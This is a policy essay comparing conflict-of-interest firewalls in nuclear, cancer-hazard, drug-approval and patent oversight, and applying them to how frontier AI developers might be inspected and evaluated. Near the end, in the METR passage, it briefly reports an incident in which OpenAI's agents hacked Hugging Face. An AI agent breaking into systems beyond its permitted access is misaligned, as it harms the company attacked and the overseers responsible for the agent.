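How electric utilities handled coal is more informative. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less clear about two of its coal units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). He thought the involvement of chief executives was the key to INPO's success. Utilities had also opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in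 Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

Utilities probably cared no more about safety at their reactors than at their coal plants, but at the reactors they faced both demanding peer inspections and a strong regulator. The comparison cannot show which of these mattered more, though it suggests that an industry's willingness to police itself depends on its circumstances.

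### Secret grades

INPO shares its grades with utilities and their insurer but not with the public, so people who live near a plant cannot find out whether other utilities consider it badly run. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

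*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But the NRC had relied on INPO to some extent before. In 1982 it cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

The auditors were more critical of how the NRC handled warnings. The agency published about 90 notices a year telling plants about potential safety problems. About 12 times in two years, it decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already alerted the utilities privately. One of these cases involved incorrectly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices regardless of what INPO had done.

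INPO told the auditors that publicity would make its inspections less useful. It said staff would be less candid, and utilities would become defensive and try to meet legal requirements instead of exceeding them. A federal court accepted a related argument in 1990, finding that the NRC would be less effective if it could not keep INPO's reports on plant problems confidential.

INPO's argument for secrecy is convincing for its evaluations, because inspectors learn more when people can admit mistakes in private. It is less convincing for a general warning about faulty valves, which the NRC had been preparing to publish itself. Plants still had to report shutdowns and other significant events to the NRC, which made those reports public.

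The two bodies also had rules to limit INPO's influence. The NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not copy them or base regulatory action on them. Utilities had to report serious safety problems to the NRC separately. NRC officials could exchange information with INPO at their regular meetings, for which they published the minutes, but could not ask for its advice on policy. In effect, these rules were a firewall that let the industry help check compliance but gave INPO no privileged part in drafting or deciding the law.

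### Would this work for AI developers?

INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, the Nuclear Energy Institute, so its inspectors do not work for the organisation that argues against new rules. The separation is incomplete, because the same utilities support both. In 1994 the institute's chairman was also the chief executive of American Electric Power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing by Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) on Their Nuclear Regulatory Review Study* (1994).

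Frontier developers do not currently separate writing safety rules from lobbying. Anthropic, for example, writes its own safety policy and has offered Congress a bill of its own. The industry standards body it is discussing with Google and OpenAI could still be independent of lobbying if the companies barred it from taking positions on legislation and gave it its own leadership. The oil industry had the same option, but API kept control of the industry's safety body.

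Nuclear utilities also had good reason to worry about one another's plants. The American industry did not expand for three decades after Three Mile Island, and utilities shared the cost of damage to any member's plant through their mutual insurer. Oil companies could also be hurt by one another's accidents. After Macondo, the government suspended deepwater drilling even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

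AI developers only partly meet this condition. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict all of them, but a smaller failure might send customers to a competitor. The US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk but did not extend the designation to its rivals. No accident had prompted that decision, so it is only weak evidence of what a government would do after one. Developers could increase their shared exposure by insuring one another, as the utilities did.

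No US federal agency licenses frontier AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors, and Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only under narrow conditions. The European Union has gone further, but most frontier developers are American. Legal power alone would not be enough. The US government owned the seabed where BP was drilling and could set almost any terms, but its regulator lacked the expertise and independence to use that power well.

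Trade secrets would be a harder problem in offshore oil than in nuclear power. Nuclear plants used a small number of known designs, so an engineer visiting from another utility could learn few secrets. ExxonMobil's chief executive told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but the head of the drilling regulator warned that oil companies might not want competitors to see their technology. Oil executives also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

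AI developers compete for many of the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic could learn how it trains its models. The companies publish safety frameworks that state which risks they test for and how they will respond, but some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies hold back other information. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent inspectors rather than engineers on loan from competitors. It could still tell all its members about a problem without naming the company where it happened, as INPO does with nuclear plants.

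Familiar technology also helped INPO's inspectors. ExxonMobil's chief executive thought oil companies could copy only part of INPO's approach, because they keep moving to new places and using new equipment. AI changes even faster. An experienced reactor operator can recognise a badly run plant, but nobody has comparable experience judging whether a new frontier model is safe. Inspectors from several AI companies could approve a dangerous model even if they all acted in good faith.

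## Medicines and cancer panels: hearing conflicted experts without letting them decide

INPO's inspectors work for the nuclear industry or its own safety body, and they grade the plants. Panels that assess medicines and cancer hazards also need people who know an industry from the inside, but some let these people only give evidence and leave the verdict to experts with no financial stake. This firewall is less strict than the tobacco guidelines, which keep company staff off government advisory groups. How well it works depends on what conflicted experts may write and whether they can stay in the room while the others decide.

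### Specialists and observers at IARC

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes panels of scientists, called Working Groups, to judge whether chemicals, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. Each group meets for about eight days. Governments use the findings when deciding what to regulate, but IARC does not recommend rules. In the preamble to its reviews, IARC (2019) sets out what each participant may do.

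Working Group members must have no conflict of interest. They write the review, discuss it and classify the evidence, and only a member can chair the meeting. The members try to reach consensus instead of voting, but the chair may poll them when it is unclear whether they agree.

IARC's Invited Specialists have knowledge that the group needs, but also a conflict of interest serious enough to keep them out of the evaluation. IARC invites only a few. They can join the discussions, but they cannot chair them or help classify the evidence. They may draft only the section on exposure, which covers what the substance is, how companies make and use it, and how people come into contact with it. A manufacturer's chemist may well know this better than anyone else in the room.

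The exposure section also reviews how well the main human studies measured exposure. A study with poor measurements deserves less weight, so whoever writes that review could affect the verdict. IARC forbids specialists to draft anything that describes or interprets cancer data, which should probably keep them from writing the review, but the rule is not explicit.

Observers may not draft or evaluate anything, and may speak only when the chair allows it. The same limits apply to representatives of health agencies, so a company scientist whom IARC invites as a specialist can take a larger part in the discussion than a government regulator.

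IARC also restricts what counts as evidence. Its Working Groups normally rely on research that anyone can read. If a company wants them to consider an unpublished study of a pesticide or medicine, it has to make enough of the study public for the group to check for selective reporting. A specialist can therefore help the group understand the evidence, and the group can check what she says against it.

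The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, complains that IARC lets scientists who work outside universities and research institutes attend only as observers. The complaint overlooks the Invited Specialists, though there are few of them. The council also wanted IARC to open its drafts to public comment, but IARC did not agree. The request is reasonable, because companies could then point out mistakes without sitting on the panel.

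### The European Medicines Agency's expert witness

The European Medicines Agency evaluates medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise them. Under the policy that the European Medicines Agency (2024) has applied since May 2025, people who currently work for a drug company, advise one on general matters or own shares in one generally cannot take part in the agency's work. They face restrictions for three years after a job or consultancy ends, but selling shares ends the restrictions that came with owning them.

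When only a few people have the expertise the agency needs, and their interests would normally rule them out, the agency can invite one of them as an "expert witness". The witness gives written or oral evidence but takes no part in the committee's discussions or conclusions. If the committee is considering a particular product, the witness can attend only while the product's maker is also present, and the maker can ask the witness questions.

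| Participant | May draft | May join the discussion | May take part in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC Working Group member | Any section | Yes | Yes |
| IARC Invited Specialist | Exposure section only | Yes | No |
| IARC observer or health agency representative | Nothing | Only when the chair allows | No |
| European Medicines Agency expert witness | Own testimony only | No, but answers questions | No |

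The European Patients' Forum supports the role because patients with valuable experience of a disease may have conflicts too. But EPF (2024) asked for clearer criteria on when the agency would use the role. The final policy still leaves the agency to judge when expertise is scarce enough to justify using it.

The agency tightened its policy after losing a court case. In 2018 a French company, D & A Pharma, applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The agency's medicines committee opposed it, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee then consulted a group of outside experts. One was leading a trial of another company's treatment for alcohol dependence, and another advised two drug companies on particular products. The committee rejected Hopveus again, and the Commission refused to authorise it in July 2020.

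A lower EU court dismissed the company's challenge, partly because the company had no evidence that either expert had said anything biased, and partly because the group had given its opinion collectively. In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both reasons, holding that a legitimate doubt about an expert's impartiality is enough. The company could hardly have proved bias, because the group's discussions were confidential. The court also held that a collective opinion does not cancel out one member's influence on the discussion, even if that member has no leading role.

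The agency's policy at the time let the lead investigator of a drug trial discuss the relevant drug if she left before the final deliberations and vote. The court ruled that this restriction was not enough for an expert who was testing a rival drug, because the rival's maker could gain a lot if the agency refused the drug under review. By this reasoning, an IARC specialist who is barred from classifying the evidence but can argue about it all week may still have too much influence.

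The court annulled the refusal of Hopveus because the agency should have consulted its standing psychiatry group. It did not have to decide whether the two experts' conflicts would have justified annulment on their own.

Three days before the ruling, the agency's neurology group had met to give advice on lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The agency threw out that advice because of the ruling, which delayed its decision on the drug, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024).

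The long-term effect on the supply of experts is harder to judge. Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reported a warning from the drug industry's European federation that strict interpretations of the new policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised. But the European Medicines Agency's annual report on independence for 2025 gives little sign that experts are leaving in large numbers. The agency listed 5,276 experts at the end of that year. Only four members of its committees and other groups had interests that the new policy ruled out, and all four gave them up to stay. The federation could still be right, because these figures leave out specialists who never applied and meetings for which the agency had to settle for its second choice.

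### Did a cap on waivers empty American panels?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, but does not have to follow it. Members with a financial interest in the outcome need a waiver to take part. The agency has long competed with companies for the same scientists, which McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call the "shared pool" dilemma. The 92 committee members they surveyed generally thought the process was impartial, but acknowledged that it was hard to recruit scientists who were both qualified and disinterested.

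In 2007 Congress capped the share of places at meetings that members could fill under a waiver. The cap for 2008 was 95% of the 2007 share, falling in steps to 75% in 2012, according to the law's text as published by GPO, the government's printing office. In 2010 the cap allowed waivers for about 13% of the members taking part in meetings.

FDA officials said the rules made recruitment difficult. In July 2011 Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, told Congress that the FDA had delayed some meetings after finding conflicts of interest among the people it had nominated. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

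The agency's own figures make it hard to blame the cap. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight (2011) wrote to the FDA that waivers had never exceeded 5%, so the agency could have granted more than twice as many without reaching the limit. The share of committee seats that were vacant fell from 33% in 2009 to 23% in 2011, even as the cap tightened. A later analysis by Wood and Mador in *Science*, reported by Medical Xpress (2013), found that the agency did not reach the cap in any year.

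Other parts of the 2007 law may have contributed to the vacancies. It allowed a waiver only if a committee needed one to get essential expertise, and some scientists may have decided that the financial checks were not worth the trouble. RPM Report's *Conflict Over Conflicts* described recruitment as a persistent challenge, especially since Congress tightened the rules. Measuring that effect would require comparable vacancy rates from before 2007.

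If the checks were the real obstacle, removing the cap would not have helped much. But Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*, which put vacancies at up to 24% in fiscal year 2012, suggested that the looser rules might not change the FDA's practices much but could make empty seats easier to fill.

### How members with financial ties vote

Strict rules are worth some trouble only if financial ties affect what experts decide. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared the financial interests of 1,379 committee members with the 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

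Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the company, a member with those ties would have about a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties, which would turn an even chance into 83%.

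Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to support the company than members with no ties. Their interests may have offset one another. They may also have been leading experts whom every company wanted to hire, so they had less to lose by annoying any one of them. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the Milbank Quarterly's summary of the study, adds that members who received honoraria from both sides were less likely than members without ties to vote for the company.

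None of this proves that money changed anyone's vote. Companies may choose advisers who already think well of their drugs, and those advisers might have voted the same way without being paid. A regulator might still want to keep them from voting, because otherwise a company could fill a committee with supporters by passing over its critics when it hires advisers. Other studies have found weaker links between conflicts and votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed. In 2006 Lurie and colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the result at any of the 76 product meetings they analysed.

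Votes may also be the wrong measure of a member's influence. The FDA considers a member's main impact to be their contribution to the discussion, according to a statement quoted in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026). Kanter and Mankowitz found that a firewall around scientists can leave other routes for industry influence. Between 2013 and 2022, 38% of the FDA's drug committee meetings included a patient or consumer representative who was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review.

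### Do stricter rules produce weaker panels?

Companies tend to hire the people who know most, so excluding anyone with a conflict could leave a committee with less able members. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), which the FDA commissioned just before the cap took effect, scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, compared with 0.31 for those without.

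Ackerley and colleagues also looked for people who could replace 17 of the members who had waivers. They found 70 candidates who scored at least as high as members with waivers did on average, but many of the 70 seemed likely to need waivers too. The researchers did not ask whether any of the candidates would serve. The Project On Government Oversight was more optimistic, citing a survey in which almost half of American academic researchers had no relationship with industry. But a researcher with no ties may also know little about the drug in question.

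*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that after Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and members became more likely to vote for approval. If members with conflicts had been pushing drugs through, one would expect members to have become less likely to vote for approval. The more experienced members may have been better at spotting a drug's weaknesses, though the drugs under review may also have changed.

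Cooper and Golec provide the best evidence that excluding conflicted experts has a drawback. Their evidence falls well short of showing that committees gave worse advice, because approving more drugs is a mistake only if the extra drugs should have been rejected. Publication and citation counts are also a crude measure of whether someone understands a particular treatment. A witness role would recover some of the lost knowledge, since an expert who cannot vote can still explain what a trial's results mean.

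### Why disclosure is not enough

A simpler rule would let experts with conflicts take part as usual and tell everyone about their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in several jars after a brief look from a distance, with advice from other students who had seen the jars up close. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimates were accurate and others more when the estimates were high. Some students advised by the second group knew how their adviser was paid, and some did not.

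Advisers who earned more from accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more from high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and $24 when it was disclosed. The students receiving the advice discounted it more after a disclosure, but the extra discount was less than $3, while the advice had risen by $4. Disclosure lowered the students' earnings and raised the advisers' earnings.

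In a second set of experiments, published in 2011, the same researchers found two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some exaggerated because they expected the listener to discount their advice, as the company does in the worked example. Others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Listeners did better when they could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice.

Later results vary. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped in a similar game. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers avoid a conflict, and found that more of them did so when they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule may therefore do more good before an expert accepts a company's money than afterwards. Students advising strangers have less reputation to protect than scientists on a public panel, so the size of the effect in the first experiment is a poor guide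 to the effect on a panel.

Experts who disclose a conflict can still be far from neutral. About a quarter of the public speakers at FDA committee meetings disclosed financial conflicts, according to Gentilini and colleagues. In the studies they reviewed, these speakers had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. A panel that hears industry witnesses should expect the same and needs an independent way to check their testimony.

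### An AI engineer as a witness

Suppose a government AI safety institute wants a standard test of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It appoints a panel of scientists who don't currently work for, consult for or own shares in an AI company. A frontier developer's engineers have run tests like this for years, and the panel wants to hear from them.

Under IARC's approach, an engineer could draft a factual section on how developers train models, how people use them and what has gone wrong in earlier tests. The panel would write the test and set the score at which a model counts as dangerous. An engineer who owns shares in her employer should have no part in choosing that score, because she has the kind of tie to a single company that Pham-Kanter found among members who favoured that company.

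She would then answer questions at a hearing, as the European Medicines Agency's witnesses do. Engineers from rival developers should question her there, because each company has reason to prefer a test its own models do well on. The hearing should also be on the record. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco exposed weaknesses in the cigarette test when they argued over Barclay, but settled the dispute in private.

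The panel would also need evidence beyond testimony. IARC can insist on public evidence, but publishing detailed results about biological weapons could help someone make them. The panel should instead have the legal power to see, in confidence, every relevant test the developer has run. Otherwise the engineer could mislead the panel by leaving out tests, even if everything she said was true.

It is harder to say whether she should stay for the discussion, since she could correct the panel's mistakes but also talk it into a weaker test. A sensible compromise would be to let her join technical sessions on whether the test works, but exclude her when the panel decides how strict it should be. The panel could also publish its draft and reply to written comments, so that she could still correct mistakes after leaving.

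The panel may have trouble finding enough independent members. The European Union already has a scientific panel on AI whose members must be independent of developers, but people at a few companies have much of the most recent experience. A three-year cooling-off period like the European Medicines Agency's would also exclude those who leave until much of what they knew was out of date. They could appear as witnesses in the meantime, so the panel could learn from someone who left a developer last month without giving her a say in the standard.

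## Secondments and revolving doors: what happens when staff change sides

A witness who left a developer last month can answer only the questions a panel thinks to ask. If the government hired her instead, she could use what she knew every day. But she might own shares in her old employer or hope to go back, which could tempt her to favor it. Officials who have never worked in industry can face a similar temptation, because many of the best-paid jobs open to them are at companies they regulate.

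### Two rival predictions

*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) describes two hypotheses about how an official behaves if she hopes to join the industry later. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, she goes easy on possible employers and spends her time making contacts. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, she enforces the rules aggressively, because this builds and advertises skills that employers will pay for.

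People who arrive from industry may stay loyal to their former colleagues, or they may know where companies hide their problems.

Officials can favour a company without making a corrupt deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who has seen lenient colleagues get good jobs can be lenient in the hope of getting one too, and this leaves no evidence. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns across many decisions.

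### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The most detailed study covers the US Patent and Trademark Office, where even junior examiners have wide discretion over who gets a patent. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications. An examiner with two years' service earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. They could not have produced this gap by picking easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group. The gap also remained when the researchers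 compared the same examiner's decisions across firms, so differences in generosity between examiners do not explain it.

An examiner might still have favoured a firm because he admired its work, and joined it for the same reason. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann set aside the firm that hired each examiner and looked at other firms in the same ZIP code, where he might also have applied. Those firms' grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher. Examiners who later left for law firms were also more lenient with firms near their old universities, where they often ended up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. Favouritism towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

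The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests lower quality. This is good evidence that the prospect of a job made examiners' decisions worse.

### Enforcement lawyers, bank supervisors and drug reviewers

deHaan and colleagues found something close to the opposite at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. An early version of their study followed 336 SEC lawyers involved in civil lawsuits between 1990 and 2007, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC’s Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). Lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the SEC had tended to be more aggressive, for example in naming chief executives as defendants.

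In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) accepted the study's findings but pointed to a gap. The study looked only at lawyers involved in litigation, and POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached that stage. If a lawyer dropped an investigation early as a favour to a future employer, the case would never enter the data. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

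Bank supervisors also change sides often. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used online CVs to reconstruct the careers of more than 35,000 current and former regulators. About 10% of the sample moved between regulators and industry each year, according to an economist's blog post about the paper (Cochrane, 2014).

Lucca and colleagues found that more bank supervisors left their agencies when enforcement was intense, and that even more people joined. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, one would expect more of them to leave when enforcement was slack. The researchers think the pattern fits "regulatory schooling", in which supervisors learn complicated rules and banks then pay for that knowledge. That would be less harmful than favouritism, though it gives supervisors a reason to like complicated rules. The study tracks job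 moves rather than supervisors' decisions, so it could miss a supervisor who went easy on one particular bank.

FDA drug reviewers often leave for industry too. Bien and Prasad tracked 55 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from 2001 through 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Prasad worried that the prospect of such a job might make reviewers more agreeable, but the study found no impropriety, as The Scientist's *Q&A* reported. The study counted where reviewers went but did not compare their decisions, so it doesn't show whether he was right.

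### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is probably what future employers can learn from an official's work. A firm that defends companies against the SEC needs good litigators, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by pursuing a hard case in open court. A patent examiner gains little reputation from a well-reasoned rejection. The examiner's name appears on the office's letters to the law firm, so the firm knows who rejected the application, but few other people notice. Supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without close review.

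The studies also differ in what they compared. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. The SEC study compared lawyers with one another, and a lawyer who is tough in general could still spare one defendant. Research on credit-rating analysts, which Tabakovic and Wollmann review, suggests that someone can do good work overall and still favor a future employer. Analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, but one study found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

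People who evaluate AI models may be closer to the patent examiners. They judge the work of possible employers, and much of what they see is confidential. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an evaluator who might want to work for any of them has a reason to be lenient with all of them. Publishing evaluations under the evaluators' names would help, because a developer hiring testers could then see who was good at finding faults.

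All of these results concern people leaving government, and there is much less evidence on people who arrive from industry. Bank regulators hired more staff when enforcement was intense, which would be surprising if recruits usually weakened it, but Lucca and colleagues did not measure how recruits treated their former employers. The FDA committee members who favoured particular companies had financial ties to them at the time, so their votes are weak evidence of how someone would act after resigning from a company and selling her shares.

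Seniority may also matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the patent findings with Cox and Thomas's concern that SEC division heads may expose the agency to cultural biases. A division head who shares the industry's outlook can influence every case without favouring any one company.

### Japan's no-return rule

In Japan, people call the move from a ministry to the industry it supervises *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven", as Brezis and Cariolle note in *Financial Sector Regulation and the Revolving Door in US Commercial Banks*. Japan's nuclear regulator had a related problem within the government. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials rotated between regulating the industry and promoting it.

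In July 2012, the commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the Fukushima nuclear disaster reported that the disaster was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. Both the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known that the plant needed strengthening. Officials had told utilities they did not have to plan for a long loss of all electrical power, then asked them to write the justification. The tsunami caused such a loss. The commission also blamed the regulators' lack of expertise, which left them dependent on the companies.

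Japan opened a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry in September 2012. The law that created it barred its staff from transferring to government organisations that promote nuclear power, a ban known as the no-return rule. Officials on secondment are posted temporarily and normally return to their original employer, which gives them a reason to please that employer. The rule was meant to remove this incentive while letting the new authority keep experienced people from the old one.

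For the first five years, the rule allowed staff to go back if there were unavoidable reasons, taking account of their wishes and abilities. It banned moves only to organisations responsible for promoting nuclear power, so staff could still move to other parts of the ministry. It also did not stop them from taking jobs with utilities, which other civil service rules covered.

Nobody has isolated the rule's effect on recruitment. Ministry officials had to give up part of a normal career to join the authority, which must have put some of them off. Even after the authority absorbed a separate body of technical experts in 2014, an international review team advised it in 2016 to do more to attract experienced staff. But Japan had few nuclear safety specialists outside the industry, so the authority might have struggled to recruit them even without the rule.

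The rule also did not address the outlook officials brought with them. Most of the authority's first staff came from the old regulator, and by 2022 former ministry officials held the top three posts in its secretariat.

### Who has moved in AI

The table lists some moves between governments, frontier developers and independent research. The source for the moves into companies is Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which also reports criticism that developers hire officials to influence policy.

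| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | White House adviser who helped draft America's AI Action Plan | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, February 2026 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a British research agency | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR, September 2026 |
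| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | Independent safety research, September 2026 |

Benton and Engels raised concerns about increasingly capable AI, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). People who leave a company because they worry about its products are unlikely to treat it leniently, though they may be biased against it. None of these moves in either direction shows that anyone made a worse decision in office.

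In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its AI safety institute. The department replaced him before he had finished joining. An official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration had pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

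His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman then became acting director, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Raman also runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and had been dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026).

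In November the centre still had no permanent head, and it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

If Burns did lose the job over his ties to Anthropic, the administration in effect applied a firewall to one person. Given the defence department's dispute with Anthropic, the objection may have been to that company rather than to industry experience in general. A written rule that applied equally to former employees of every developer would be easier to defend, and would let candidates know whether they were eligible before they gave up a job. But it would not have made CAISI independent of the White House, which can pressure a director from a university as easily as one from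 Anthropic.

### Paul Christiano and METR

Paul Christiano has worked for an AI developer, a non-profit and the US government. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He was involved with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, but left it when he joined the government in 2024, Financial News reports. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST.

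In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and the board's safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government job in the past tense. But the foundation said in its announcement that he was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI and would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

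A narrower recusal would not have been enough, because federal law treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if he sits on its board, and a poor test result for a rival's model could help OpenAI. The recusal protects CAISI's impartiality, but it also keeps Christiano away from the work he knows best, since he had designed and run the government's tests of leading models. The government loses much more than it would by recusing an official who had a conflict with only one of hundreds of companies.

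Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He also wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which would make it less important to trust him or anyone else on a board.

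Some people who share his worries still objected. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to act with less integrity. This is one person's judgement, but selling shares would not remove the influence it describes.

Christiano's appointment also raised questions about METR, a non-profit third-party evaluator that began as part of the Alignment Research Center. METR had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano. Some critics also object to METR's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

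METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

The funding policy removes one important conflict. The timing is less reassuring than it sounds, because Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism before people changed jobs. The important date is therefore when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the appointment, which METR did not give in its reply. US ethics rules for federal employees treat a company as a possible source of bias when an employee's spouse is "seeking to serve" as a director, not only after the spouse has joined. Those rules do not apply to a private non-profit like METR, and there is no sign that the marriage affected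 its findings. But governments may come to rely on METR's evaluations, so it could adopt the same standard and publish its recusals.

### Staff on loan

Secondments let a government borrow someone with current knowledge of AI without asking her to give up her career. They also sharpen the conflict of interest, because a secondee expects to go back to industry, while a permanent recruit might not.

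In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, a plan to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years. Most would be early in their careers, but partner companies, including OpenAI, could also let experienced managers take leave to join. The government pays participants as federal employees, and US law generally forbids companies from topping up an official's salary for government work.

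Recruits can generally keep their shares, but they must stay out of particular matters that would directly affect the shares' value unless they get a waiver or qualify for an exemption, such as the one for small holdings in listed companies. If they have arranged to return to an employer, the law treats its financial interests as theirs, even if they own no shares. Ethics rules also discourage officials from handling specific matters involving anyone they worked for in the past year.

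These restrictions would probably cover a safety rule for frontier developers because it would affect so few companies. Someone on leave from OpenAI would need a waiver to help write the rule, but could still do unrelated work such as helping the tax authority modernise its software. The United States therefore has a narrow firewall for staff on loan. Its strength depends on how freely agencies grant waivers and whether anyone outside the agency can see them.

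These rules work less well when the tie is not directly financial. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called those ties a conflict of interest.

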